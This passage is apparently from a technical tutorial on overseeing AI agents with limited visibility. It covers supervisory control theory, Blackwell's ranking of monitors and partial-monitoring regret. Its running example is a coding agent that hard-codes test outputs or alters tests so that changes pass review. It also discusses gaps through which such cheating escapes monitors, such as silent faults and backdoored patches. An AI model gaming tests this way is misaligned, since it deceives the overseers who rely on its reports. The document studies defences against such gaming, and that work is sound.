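One way to get a single largest rule is to require normality, a stricter condition than observability. Under normality, if the rules permit a history, they must also permit every possible history that looks the same. Su, in the lecture slides *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, gives a formula for the largest normal part of a specification, which removes every permitted history that looks like a forbidden one. Under the "not both" rule, the only forbidden history is "edit, hard-code, pass, merge". It looks like "edit, pass, merge", so the formula removes that history too, leaving the rule "never merge".

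Normality is restrictive because it stops the supervisor from forbidding events it cannot see. If the company starts from "never hard-code" instead, the largest normal part doesn't even let the agent edit the program, since an edit alone looks the same to the supervisor as an edit followed by hard-coding. The company would lose all the agent's work even though it already has a safeguard against hard-coding. This restriction disappears if the supervisor can see every event it has to forbid, because an observable rule is then also normal.

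Su also gives an example in which the position of a sensor determines whether the computation finds a solution. Two cars drive through a warehouse with four tracks and must not be on any of the first three at the same time. The supervisor sees each car enter track 1 and track 4. The largest normal solution then needs only one traffic light, at track 1. If the second sensor is moved from the entrance of track 4 to the entrance of track 3, the computation returns an empty result. Su leaves the explanation as homework. The likely reason is that the supervisor no longer sees a car leave track 3, so it cannot tell when the other car may enter.

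Cai and colleagues propose relative observability, which is stricter than observability but less strict than normality. They fix a background set of histories C̄ that contains K̄, and require the following whenever O(u) = O(v), for every event σ:

if uσ ∈ K̄, v ∈ C̄ and vσ ∈ L(G), then vσ ∈ K̄.

A second condition requires that when two histories look alike, either both count as permitted completions or neither does. The main difference from observability is that v can be any history in the background set, even one that the rule under test forbids. All candidate rules are therefore tested against the same set of histories, and combining rules that pass produces a rule that also passes. If the combined rule permits uσ, then at least one of the original rules permits it. That rule must also permit vσ, so the combined rule does too.

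The result depends on the background set. If it contains every history permitted by "not both", including the hard-coded one, the largest solution is again "never merge". If it contains only the histories permitted by "never hard-code", the company can keep that whole rule, whereas normality would have forbidden the agent even to edit. Relative observability can therefore use prevention only if the designers commit to it when they choose the background set. In examples with a guideway and automated guided vehicles, Cai and colleagues found that their method permitted strictly more behaviour than normality did.

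### Several supervisors with different views

Two supervisors can sometimes enforce a rule that neither could enforce alone. Suppose tests can also fail, and the company wants to merge only changes that pass without hard-coding. A reviewer sees the test result but not the hard-coding, while a code scanner detects hard-coding but has no access to the test result. If each can veto a merge, the reviewer blocks changes that fail and the scanner blocks hard-coded ones.

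The corresponding condition is co-observability. When supervisors act by veto, it requires that whenever the rules forbid a possible event, at least one supervisor able to block the event knows that it is forbidden. Other ways of combining decisions can enforce some rules that vetoes cannot. Ritsuka and Rudie describe a scheme in which a supervisor that is unsure about an event votes weakly against it if another supervisor would know when the event had to be allowed. In that case, the other supervisor can overrule the weak vote.

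Adding supervisors does not guarantee that a largest rule exists. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2016), in *Relative Coobservability in Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, note that combining two co-observable rules may give one that is not co-observable, and they extend their earlier remedy to this case. More supervisors also make checking slower. In *A New Approach for Verification of Delay Coobservability of Discrete-Event Systems* (2021), which deals with observations that arrive late, the number of states to check grows like |Q|ⁿ⁺¹ for n supervisors and a system with |Q| states. A system with 100 states gives a million states to check for two supervisors and a trillion for five, before counting the delays.

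Supervisors can also share what they see. In *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication*, Komenda and Masopust (2015) let each supervisor pass some of the events it observes to others, and choose those events so that the resulting rule is guaranteed to be co-observable. Combining observers of an AI system raises further problems, such as errors that the observers have in common.

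### Supervisors for learning agents

A supervisor that forbids actions during training may stop a reinforcement learner from discovering which actions are good. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, studies when this can be avoided. In one example, a robot moves on a 4 × 4 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, and the supervisor forbids two right moves in a row. A robot that has just moved right into the second square of the top row cannot move right again, but one that reached the same square by going down, right and up can. The supervisor's rule depends on the whole sequence of actions, so it may forbid an action on one visit to a square and allow it on the next.

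Chen proves that the robot can still try every action in every square if, for each square and action, some permitted sequence leads to the square and then allows the action. With a suitable learning rule, the robot's value estimates can then converge to those of the unrestricted task. The condition fails if the robot may move right only immediately after moving down. No downward move ends in the top row, so the robot can never try moving right there.

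Because the learned values describe the unrestricted task, a policy based on them may still choose two right moves in a row, so the supervisor might have to remain after training. Chen's supervisor has a much easier job than the code reviewer, since it sees every action and can forbid any of them. Chen's supervisor can work without a model of the environment, but checking in advance whether the learner can still find the best policy requires a known environment in which actions have no random effects.

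Gu and Zhu apply the theory to language model agents. They place a supervisor between the model and its tools, and track approvals, budgets and freezes in a Petri net, in which each event uses up some markers and produces others. An approval is a marker that a release uses up, so the agent cannot use one approval for two releases. Their guarantee holds for any sequence of tool calls the model proposes, so they do not have to predict its behavior. But they assume the supervisor knows the full state of the net, and leave partial observation to future work.

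Gu and Zhu's supervisor checks which actions happen and in what order, but not whether their contents are harmful. They note that a permitted action may carry a patch with a backdoor. Hard-coded outputs inside a permitted edit would also get through unless a separate check caught them. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a system with a similar limit. The system can enforce rules such as "get approval before a refund", but only for behaviour that shows up in the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls.

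### When nobody has a model of the plant

To apply the observability theorem, the designers need to know L(G), the set of all histories the plant can produce. They can write this down for a water tank, but Su describes the correctness of such models as a long-standing obstacle to using the theory even in industry. The designers usually know that something is wrong if the computation returns an empty supervisor, but if it returns a working one, they have to understand that supervisor in detail to find out whether the model is wrong.

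The most dangerous mistake in modeling a coding agent is to leave out something it can do. If the designers forget about hard-coding, their model contains only edit, pass and merge. No two histories look alike, all three conditions hold, and a supervisor that merges every passing change appears correct. The same happens if the company hides the expected outputs but the agent finds another way to cheat, such as altering the tests. The reviewer then trusts "edit, pass" more than before, without good reason.

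Including too many possible histories is safer than including too few, because a supervisor that keeps a set of histories within the rules also keeps every subset within them. But each extra hidden event can create more histories that look alike to the supervisor, which may end up forbidding everything useful.

Even a detailed model protects the real system only if it matches how that system behaves. Gu and Zhu list four assumptions and show that dropping any of them can lead to an unsafe state. The model has to start in the right state, follow each real step correctly and count every unsafe state as forbidden, and no action or outside event may bypass the supervisor. These assumptions could fail if, for example, the software classified a command that deletes the production database as one that deletes a test copy, or if an incident froze releases and nobody reported the freeze to the supervisor.

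Another option is to learn the model from data. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that estimates how likely an agent is to satisfy a safety requirement, using a learned Markov chain (a table of probabilities for moving from one state to the next). The monitor has been applied to autonomous driving and household robots. This approach avoids writing the plant model by hand, but it gives a probability instead of a guarantee. If the data contain only what the reviewer sees, the learned chain cannot distinguish a real fix from a hard-coded one either.

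## When one view is better than another for every decision

Suppose a company that reviews an agent's code wants a better view of each change and must choose one of several monitors to buy. A monitor is a program that reads a change after it passes its tests and flags it if the outputs look hard-coded. The monitors make different mistakes, but one is sometimes better than another no matter how the company uses their reports. The statistician David Blackwell worked out exactly when this is true in two papers, published in 1951 and 1953.

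### Experiments and garblings

Statisticians call a source of information an experiment. *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (Mariucci, 2016) defines an experiment as a set of possible observations with a probability distribution over them for each state of the world. In this example, the two states are that a passing change is good (s1) or hard-coded (s2). Each monitor has two signals, a flag or no flag.

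| Monitor | Hard-coded changes flagged | Good changes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% |
| B | 65% | 35% |
| C | 50% | 0% |

Monitor B is a garbling of A, meaning that its reports are equivalent to A's with random noise added. If a fault flips a quarter of A's reports at random, the share of hard-coded changes that are flagged becomes 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, and the share of good changes that are flagged becomes 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. These are the same as B's rates.

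In general, let P(y | s) be the probability of signal y in state s under experiment P, and Q(z | s) the probability of signal z under experiment Q. Then Q is a garbling of P if there are probabilities K(z | y), the same in every state, such that

Q(z | s) = Σ K(z | y) P(y | s), summing over the signals y.

K must not depend on s. If it did, the "noise" could carry information about s, and someone who already knew which changes were hard-coded could garble A into a perfect monitor.

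### Blackwell's theorem and its easy half

A decision problem consists of some actions, a payoff for each action in each state, and a prior probability for each state. By Blackwell's theorem, P allows at least as high an expected payoff as Q in every decision problem if and only if Q is a garbling of P. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states the theorem for finite sets.

One direction is easy to prove. Suppose Q is a garbling of P, and take any rule for acting on Q's signals. Someone who sees P's signal y can draw a signal z with probability K(z | y) and apply the rule to z. In every state s, z comes up with probability Q(z | s), so each action has the same probability as under Q. The expected payoff is therefore the same as under Q for any payoffs and any prior, and the best rule for P does at least as well.

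A company that owns A never needs B, because it could reproduce B's reports by flipping a quarter of A's.

### Why A and C have no ranking

Neither A nor C is a garbling of the other. C never flags a good change, so someone imitating C from A's reports must never flag one either. Good changes produce both of A's signals, so the imitator could never raise a flag, while C flags half of the hard-coded changes.

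To imitate A, someone with C's reports must flag 20% of good changes. C clears every good change, so the imitator has to flag 20% of the changes that C clears. Even if the imitator also keeps all of C's flags, they catch only 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of hard-coded changes, while A catches 80%.

By Blackwell's theorem, each monitor must then be better than the other in some decision problem. The merge decision provides examples of both, depending on L. As before, let 10% of passing changes be hard-coded, with a loss of 1 for rejecting a good change and L for merging a bad one. A company that follows A's reports loses 0.1 × 0.2 × L + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.02L + 0.18 per change on average, and one that follows C's loses 0.05L. The company can also ignore the monitor, which is sometimes the best rule.

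| Loss from a wrong merge (L) | No monitor | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At L = 20, the company should reject any change with more than about a 4.8% chance of being hard-coded. If C raises no flag, that chance is still 5.3%, so the company has to reject everything and C is useless. If A raises no flag, the chance falls to 2.7%, which is low enough to merge. At L = 5, C is better because it never causes the company to reject a good fix. The two monitors are equally good at L = 6, and neither helps from L = 36 upwards.

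B is never better than C either, because B is a garbling of C. Keeping 95% of C's flags and flagging 35% of the changes C clears gives exactly B's rates.

No single score can replace this comparison. "Resolution", for example, is a common measure of how well probability judgments separate cases. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), which reports an experiment where 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancer, points out that two sets of judgments with equal resolution can support opposite decisions at different thresholds. For well-calibrated judgments, resolution is the variance of the stated probabilities. When 10% of changes are bad, resolution is about 0.043 for C and 0.015 for A, so C scores almost three times as high even though A is much better at L = 20.

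### The idea behind the hard half

The harder direction is to show that if Q is not a garbling of P, then some decision problem favours Q. *Comparing experiments in discounted problems* (2024) mentions that Blackwell used a separation argument for this in 1951. Textbook proofs still use one.

Each experiment can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its signal probabilities. The garblings of P form a convex set, because choosing at random between two garblings gives another garbling. If Q lies outside this set, a flat surface separates Q from the set. This surface gives a weight w(z, s) for each signal z and state s, such that Σ w(z, s) Q(z | s) is larger than the same sum for any garbling of P.

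These weights define a game in which the player names a signal z. The states are equally likely, and naming z in state s gives a payoff of w(z, s). A player who sees Q's signal and repeats it has a higher expected payoff than any player who sees P's signal, because every strategy based on P produces a garbling of P.

We can compare A and C by plotting each monitor's flag rate on good changes horizontally and its flag rate on hard-coded changes vertically. The garblings of C with two signals fill a parallelogram whose upper edge runs from (0, 0.5) to (1, 1). A, at (0.2, 0.8), lies above this edge, which reaches only 0.6 there. The edge has slope one half, so C can catch one more percentage point of hard-coded changes only by flagging two more points of good ones. When L = 18, these two effects exactly offset each other in the merge decision. C then loses 0.90, no better than rejecting everything,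 and A loses 0.54.

### Finer views, and views that suit one task

When observations involve no chance, Blackwell's order reduces to a comparison of cells. If an observation map O₁ is finer than another map O₂, each observation from O₁ determines what O₂ would have shown, so O₂ is a garbling of O₁ with no noise. Conversely, if O₂ is a garbling of O₁, it produces the same signals with the same probabilities in any two situations that share a cell of O₁. Since O₂ always gives one definite observation in each situation, it must give the same one in both. O₁ therefore separates every pair that O₂ separates.

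Even in this simple setting, many pairs of views can't be ranked. The test result distinguishes a real fix from wrong code, but not wrong code from a dead server. A light that shows only whether the server is up distinguishes the second pair but not the first.

The order is demanding because it covers every decision problem, including ones the overseer will never face. An overseer usually needs a view that is good enough for one task. A view that shows the reviewer only whether the situation is in {s1}, {s2, s3} or {s4} is worse in Blackwell's sense than seeing everything, because the reviewer can't tell hard-coded outputs from wrong code. But it passes the prescribing test because rejecting is right in both s2 and s3, so a reviewer who only has to choose the next step loses nothing by using it.

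A richer view may also not help with the decision at hand. A log with the running time and memory use of every test is finer than the word "pass" and could help engineers with dozens of other decisions. But if the real fix and the hard-coded one leave the same log, the reviewer at L = 20 still loses 0.90 per passing change. (A hard-coded program might run suspiciously fast, and then the log would help.) One reliable bit showing whether the outputs were hard-coded would cut the loss to zero, although Blackwell's order does not place that bit above the log.

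Buyers can also go wrong by comparing monitors one failure at a time. *Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) describes monitors for a system that either works or has one of two failures. Each monitor names the actual failure with some probability and otherwise issues a random report, which is "no failure" 10% of the time and each failure 45% of the time. The strong monitor's probabilities of naming the actual failure are 0.4 for failure 1 and 0.8 for failure 2, while the weak monitor's are 0.39 and 0.1. Liu proves that the weak monitor is still not a garbling of the strong one.

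Suppose the system works half of the time, 70% of failures are type 1, and the company only wants to know whether anything is wrong. The best guess based on the strong monitor is then wrong about 47% of the time, compared with about 43% for the weak monitor. The strong monitor's report of "failure 1" is evidence for failure 1 but also strong evidence against failure 2, and these effects nearly cancel when the question is whether anything is wrong.

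If a company knows its task and stakes, it can compute the expected loss under each monitor and doesn't need Blackwell's theorem. The theorem is more useful to someone who must choose a view before knowing the tasks, such as an engineer designing a logging system for many teams. When the theorem applies, nobody has to estimate L or the share of bad changes.

### How closely one experiment can imitate another

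Blackwell's order gives no answer for A and C, and it does not distinguish a near miss from a large gap. Lucien Le Cam's deficiency does. It is the smallest error that remains after garbling P to look as much like Q as possible:

δ(P, Q) = min over K of max over s of ‖KP(· | s) − Q(· | s)‖.

KP is the garbled version of P. The double bars stand for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For monitors with two signals, this is the difference between their flag rates. The minimum is in general an infimum, but some garbling attains it when there are finitely many signals.

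The best imitation of C from A's reports discards half of A's flags at random. It flags 40% of hard-coded changes and 10% of good ones, compared with C's 50% and 0%, so δ(A, C) = 0.1. The best imitation of A from C's reports keeps all of C's flags and flags a third of the remaining changes at random. It flags 67% of hard-coded changes and 33% of good ones, compared with A's 80% and 20%, so δ(C, A) is about 0.133. The deficiency depends on the direction. For example, δ(A, B) is zero because B is a garbling of A, but δ(B, A) is 0.15. Le Cam's distance between two experiments is the larger of the two deficiencies.

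Mariucci states that if all losses lie between 0 and 1, then for every rule based on Q there is a rule based on P whose expected loss is at most δ(P, Q) higher in every state. An overseer who replaces monitor Q with monitor P can therefore keep the increase in expected loss to at most δ(P, Q) on every such task.

The bound can be exact. Suppose 20% of passing changes are hard-coded and either mistake has a loss of 1. Then A has an average loss of 0.2 and C has an average loss of 0.1, and the gap equals δ(A, C). *The Le Cam distance between density estimation, Poisson processes and Gaussian white noise* (2016) points out that any such gap in average loss is a lower bound on the deficiency, so this example also proves that no better imitation of C exists.

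The bound grows with the largest possible loss, so it is much weaker when one mistake is far worse than the others. At L = 20, it guarantees only that C loses at most 20 × 0.133 ≈ 2.7 more than A. The actual difference is 0.32, and a company that rejects everything loses 0.90. Deficiencies are also hard to calculate outside small examples like this one, and Mariucci notes that explicit calculations are rare.

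### Whether more looks make up for a poor view

Suppose the company can run a monitor several times on the same change, and the reports are independent once the state is fixed. Extra looks can reverse which monitor is better. At L = 20, with the best rule for each number of looks, the losses are:

| Looks at each change | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
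| 10 | 0.042 | 0.002 |

C becomes better than A at the third look because each additional look halves the chance that a hard-coded change goes undetected, and good changes are never at risk.

Even so, C never becomes better for every decision. A signal's likelihood ratio is its probability in one state divided by its probability in another. Garbling averages these ratios, so it cannot produce one more extreme than the original signals had. Ten looks without a flag favour "good" by 1,024 to 1 with C, and by about a million to 1 with A. If a wrong merge were 20,000 times as bad as a lost fix, ten such looks would justify a merge with A but not with C. However, one flag from C proves that the change is hard-coded, which no number of flags from A can do.

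Other pairs do become ranked after enough looks. Blackwell asked in 1951 whether this could happen, and *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2019) revisits an example by Azrieli. One detector is right 90% of the time. The other gives the true answer half of the time and no information otherwise. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best guess after one look is wrong 10% of the time with the first detector and 25% with the second, though neither is a garbling of the other. After ten looks, the error rates are about 0.09% and 0.05%. Once the number of looks is large enough, the detector that sometimes gives no answer is better for every decision.

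Mu and colleagues found the general condition for two states. It uses the Rényi divergences of an experiment, a family of measures of how different its signals are in states s and s′:

R_t = (1 / (t − 1)) log Σ P(y | s)^t P(y | s′)^(1−t), for t > 0, with the limiting value at t = 1.

Large t gives more weight to rare but highly informative signals. The theorem covers experiments that have bounded likelihood ratios and differ in both their largest and smallest ratios. Under these conditions, P is better than Q for every decision at all large enough sample sizes if and only if P has the higher divergence for every t in both directions (s against s′ and s′ against s).

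The condition is necessary because, for each t, there is a decision problem in which the experiment with the higher divergence earns the higher payoff. The divergence of n independent looks is n times that of one look, so an experiment with the lower divergence at some t earns the lower payoff in that problem however many looks both get. Proving that the condition is sufficient is harder and relies on estimates of how quickly the probabilities of unlikely runs of signals shrink.

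The same theory gives the rate at which looks from one monitor can replace looks from another. Mu and colleagues show that, in large samples, one look from P can replace at least r looks from Q, where r is the smallest ratio of P's divergence to Q's. With B as P and A as Q, r is about 0.21, and the minimum occurs at t = ½. A company that has only B can therefore match A for every decision by taking about 4.7 times as many looks.

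Adding the same evidence to two experiments can also create a ranking between them. Mu and colleagues prove that, under the same conditions, P has higher divergences than Q exactly when there is some independent third experiment for which P combined with it is better than Q combined with it. The choice between two monitors may therefore depend on what else the overseer sees.

### Three or more states

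Mu and colleagues conjectured that similar inequalities, using divergences that involve several states at once, would be enough for more than two states. Liu disproved this with two monitors, called D and E here, that watch an agent that may be honest or cheat in one of two ways. Each monitor shows either red or blue.

| State | D shows red | E shows red |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First kind of cheating | 1/5 | 2/5 |
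| Second kind of cheating | 4/5 | 11/15 |

D satisfies every inequality in the conjecture, but no number of looks makes it better than E for every decision. A simple audit problem shows this for a single look. The three states are equally likely, and the overseer gets 2 for leaving an honest agent alone, 1 for auditing a cheat, and 0 for a mistake. The overseer averages 32/45, or about 0.71, with E and 2/3 with D, the same as with no monitor. The two kinds of cheating move D's signal equally far in opposite directions, so a single report does not help the overseer tell whether the agent is cheating.

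More looks help an overseer with D, but D still does not match E for every decision when both give the same number of looks. For each record of n signals, let r₁ and r₂ be its likelihood ratios for the two kinds of cheating, each relative to honesty. The product r₁r₂ is (16/25)ⁿ for every record from D, so these points lie on one curve, which bends so that any average of different points on it falls strictly above it. If E were a garbling of D, the ratios of every record from E would be averages of the ratios of D's records. But a run of n blues from E has ratios (6/5)ⁿ and (8/15)ⁿ, whose product is also (16/25)ⁿ. That point is on the curve, so it could be an average of D's points only if it coincided with one of them. If that record from D contained m blues, 4²ᵐ would have to equal 9ⁿ, which is impossible because a power of 2 cannot equal a power of 3.

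The counterexample depends on an exact tie. In *Matrix majorization in large samples* (2023), Farooq, Fritz and colleagues had already proved a slightly different version of the conjecture, which also requires strict inequalities for certain limits of the divergences. He and Cheng restate all the conditions in *Asymptotically Lossless Exact and Pivotal E-Values* (2026). One of the limits is the largest ratio, across all signals, of a signal's probability under honesty to the geometric mean of its probabilities under the two kinds of cheating. D and E tie at 5/4. A little extra noise in E's reports would break the tie, and D would then be better for every decision given enough looks.

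Farooq and colleagues assume that every signal is possible in every state, which rules out monitors like C. *Matrix Majorization in Large Samples with Varying Support Restrictions* (2024) extends the theory to some experiments in which certain signals never occur in certain states.

### Looks that repeat the same mistake

All of these results require the looks to be independent once the state is fixed, which may not be true of a real monitor. Suppose C misses half of the hard-coded changes because there are two equally common styles of hard-coding and it recognizes only one. Ten looks then catch the same half as one look, so at L = 20 the company's loss stays at 0.90 instead of falling to 0.002.

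Treating hard-coding as one state is a mistake because monitor C's reports depend on the style of hard-coding. C gives the same signal every time for good changes and for hard-coded changes in the style it misses, so running it again helps no more than rerunning the stored tests did. Before running C repeatedly, the company should find out whether it misses the same changes each time or different ones.

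## Whether feedback can ever reveal the better action

Whether a company should merge or reject changes that pass their tests depends on p, the share of those changes that are hard-coded. The company may have no idea at first what p is. If it reviews thousands of changes, it can learn the better rule from experience, but only if it sees how earlier decisions turned out. A reviewer who rejects a change usually never finds out whether it was good.

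Partial monitoring is the theory of learners who act repeatedly but never see their own losses. Rustichini began its study in 1999, and *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) completed a classification of all such problems with finitely many actions and outcomes.

### Loss tables and feedback tables

In the theory, each problem is a game with two tables, which have a row for each action and a column for each outcome. The loss table gives the loss ℓ(a, i) of action a under outcome i. The feedback table gives the signal Φ(a, i) that the learner sees. The learner knows both tables. In each of n rounds it picks an action and sees the signal, but not the outcome or the loss.

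An adversary fixes the sequence of outcomes in advance, so the results hold for any sequence, including one where cheating becomes more common over time. But the sequence cannot depend on the learner's choices, so the model does not cover a coding agent that cheats more when its reviewers relax.

Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action for the same outcomes. A reviewer with no regret can still make many mistakes, because learning can find the best rule for a given view but does not improve the view. In the earlier example where a wrong merge has a loss of 20, the best single action is to reject every passing change, which still loses 0.9 per change.

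This example has three versions of code review, which differ only in how the reviewer learns about faults. In each round, the reviewer gets one change that passes the tests and is either good or hard-coded. In the inspection version, the reviewer can also pay 2 to have an expert read the code, and then always takes the right action.

| Action | Loss if the change is good | Loss if it is hard-coded |
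|---|---|---|
| Merge | 0 | 20 |
| Reject | 1 | 0 |
| Inspect (inspection version only) | 2 | 2 |

| Version | Action | Signal if good | Signal if hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Merge | No complaint | Complaint |
| Complaints | Reject | Nothing | Nothing |
| Inspection | Merge | Nothing | Nothing |
| Inspection | Reject | Nothing | Nothing |
| Inspection | Inspect | "Good" | "Hard-coded" |
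| No feedback | Merge | Nothing | Nothing |
| No feedback | Reject | Nothing | Nothing |

### Global and local observability

Each action is best for certain mixes of outcomes. In the complaints version, a mix is the share p. Merging is best when p is below the break-even point of 1/21, and rejecting is best when p is above it. Two actions are neighbours if the regions where they are best share a border. With E outcomes, each region must have dimension E − 1 and the border must have dimension E − 2. Merging and rejecting are neighbours, and their border is the single point p = 1/21.

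To choose well, the learner has to work out on which side of each border the outcomes lie. It doesn't need to know the losses themselves for this, only the difference between the losses of neighbouring actions. A pair of actions a and b is globally observable if some function v, which gives a number for each action and signal, satisfies

Σ v(c, Φ(c, i)) = ℓ(a, i) − ℓ(b, i) for every outcome i, summing over all actions c.

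Such a function lets the learner estimate the difference. Suppose the learner picks each action c with a positive probability P(c) and then sees signal f. Then v(c, f)/P(c) equals the difference on average, because dividing by P(c) cancels the chance of picking c.

Two neighbours a and b are locally observable if v can also be zero for every action except a, b and any others that are as good as a and b along their whole border. The learner can then compare a and b without using any action that is clearly worse than both. A game is globally observable if every pair of neighbours is globally observable, and locally observable if every pair is locally observable.

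Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that the worst-case regret of the best possible learner always falls into one of four classes:

| Class | Condition | Regret over n rounds | n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | No neighbours | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | Neighbours, all locally observable | About √n | 1,000 |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | About n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | Proportional to n | 1,000,000 |

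Their proof for easy games left an extra logarithmic factor, which Lattimore and Szepesvári removed in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019). They also caution that the constants in front of these rates depend on the game and are poorly understood. Over a few hundred rounds, an easy game could therefore produce more regret than a hard one.

### Checking the three versions of code review

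The loss from merging minus the loss from rejecting is −1 for a good change and 20 for a hard-coded one. In the complaints version, the reviewer can set v(merge, no complaint) = −1, v(merge, complaint) = 20 and v(reject, nothing) = 0. These values reproduce both differences using only the signals from merging, so the pair is locally observable and the game is easy.

In the inspection version, merging and rejecting are still neighbours. The better of the two never has an expected loss above 20/21, or about 0.95, so inspecting, which has a loss of 2, is never the best choice for the change at hand. Merging and rejecting each give the same signal whether the change is good or hard-coded. Any v that uses only these signals therefore gives the same sum for both outcomes, but the sum needs to be −1 for a good change and 20 for a hard-coded one. The pair is therefore not locally observable, but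 it is globally observable, because setting v(inspect, "good") = −1 and v(inspect, "hard-coded") = 20 gives the required sums. This makes the game hard.

With no feedback, no v exists and the game is hopeless. The reviewer learns nothing from one change to the next, and the best protection is again to merge with probability 1/21, which gives an expected loss of about 0.95 per change whether the changes are good or hard-coded. If all the changes are of one kind, the best single action loses nothing, so the worst-case regret over n changes is about 0.95n, or about 952 for a thousand changes.

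A rough argument explains the two middle rates. Suppose merging and rejecting differ by Δ in average loss per change. The reviewer then needs about 1/Δ² informative signals to tell which is better. In the complaints version, each signal requires a merge, which adds at most Δ more loss on average than a rejection, so finding the better action adds about 1/Δ in total. A reviewer who never finds it incurs at most nΔ in extra loss. The worst case for the reviewer is when these two amounts are equal, at Δ = 1/√n, which gives a regret of about √n.

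An inspection, by contrast, adds at least 1.05 more loss than the better of merging and rejecting, however small Δ is. Finding the better action now adds about 1/Δ² to the regret, so the regret is largest when Δ is n^(−1/3), where it is about n^(2/3). To halve the average regret per change, the reviewer needs 4 times as many changes in an easy game and 8 times as many in a hard one.

### What moves a game from one class to another

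Reducing the loss from an inspection can make the hard game easy. If that loss is 0.5, inspecting is the best action whenever p is between 2.5% and 50%. Merging is best below that range and rejecting is best above it, so inspecting is a neighbour of both. Inspecting reveals the outcome, so both neighbouring pairs are locally observable. In general, the game is hard if the loss from an inspection is more than L/(1 + L), where L is the loss from a wrong merge, and easy otherwise. In Lattimore and Szepesvári's spam filter example, either mistake has a loss of 1, so the dividing line is ½. If inspecting has no loss, it is always best and the regret is zero.

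An inspection that costs exactly L/(1 + L) is best at only one value of p, where it ties with merging and rejecting. By 2014, Bartók and colleagues had classified almost all games, but not those with actions like this one, which can tie for best but are never the single best choice. Such an action can still provide the signal that makes a game easy.

The complaints version has a different weakness, which is that it depends on customers noticing every kind of hard-coding. Suppose they never notice one kind. The game then has a third outcome, a silent fault, for which merging loses 20 and produces no complaint. Whether the reviewer merges or rejects, a silent fault gives the same signal as a good change. But the loss from merging minus the loss from rejecting is 20 for a silent fault and −1 for a good change. No v can produce both numbers from the same signals, so the game is hopeless. A long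 record without complaints is consistent with excellent code and with code full of silent faults. Adding the inspection, with a loss of 2, would turn this into a hard game, though the company would still have to decide which changes to inspect.

The class also depends on how the learner's work is judged. In *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback*, Zhang and Tewari (2023) studied a program that repeatedly ranks the same m items and learns only whether each of its top k is relevant. If the loss counts every pair of items in the wrong order, the game is hard for k up to m − 2 and easy for k = m − 1 or m. With ten items, for example, the game is easy only if the program gets feedback on at least the top nine.

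The last two places explain the jump. Two rankings that differ only in the order of their last two items are neighbours. With nine grades, each of these rankings reveals the grade of a different one of the two items, but with eight, neither reveals anything about them. If the loss depends only on how many relevant items appear in, say, the first five places, however, the game is easy even with a single grade.

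A learner may also have information about each case before it acts, such as the length of a code change. *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studies this version and compares the learner with the best rule that uses the same information. In one example, a service can answer a question with a free, weak language model or pay 1 for a strong one. A wrong answer from the weak model costs more than 1, and the service discovers the error only if it also asks the strong model. This game is easy because asking the strong model is both the informative action and one of the two actions that could be best, as merging was in the complaints version. The extra information can greatly improve decisions, but the rates remain √n for easy games and n^(2/3) for hard ones.

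### Rewards that exist but are not always shown

In partial monitoring, an action has no effect on later outcomes. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) extends partial monitoring to agents whose actions change what happens next. The environment generates a reward after every action, and a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees it. The monitor has its own states and actions. A household robot, for example, might see its rewards only in rooms with sensors or when its owner is at home. When the monitor hides a reward, the agent receives the symbol ⊥ instead of a number. The agent still tries to maximize the sum of all rewards, seen and unseen, minus any penalty for using the monitor.

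Parisi and colleagues stress that a missing reward does not mean the owner is indifferent, since spilling water on the floor is just as bad when nobody is home. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot that waters plants and can take a penalty of 0.2 per step to see its reward. A robot that counted unseen rewards as zero never stopped taking the penalty, while one that learned to predict its rewards soon stopped and watered nearly as well as possible.

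Most of this work assumes a truthful monitor, which shows either the true reward or nothing. A reviewer who rewards every change that passes the tests, even a hard-coded one, violates this assumption. To meet it, the reviewer would have to give no reward until somebody has read the code.

Take the set of all reward functions that would produce exactly the same data for the agent, whatever it did. They agree on every reward that the monitor can show and may differ on the rest. Feedback in the form of human comparisons also leaves a set of reward functions that fit the data. Mohammedalamen and Bowling use the set to define three cases:

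- A problem is solvable if at least one policy is optimal for every reward function in the set.
- It is unsolvable if no policy is optimal for all of them.
- It is hopeless, an extreme form of unsolvable, if every policy is optimal for at least one of them.

A problem is solvable if it passes the same prescribing test, with reward functions in place of situations and policies in place of actions. Suppose a coding agent sees its reward only when someone reads a change it has merged. If reviewers read a random 5% of all changes, the problem is solvable. If they never read changes to one old part of the program, the problem is probably unsolvable, because the agent's data are consistent with either a reward or a penalty for hard-coding there. If they never read any changes, the problem is hopeless.

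### What algorithms achieve when some rewards stay hidden

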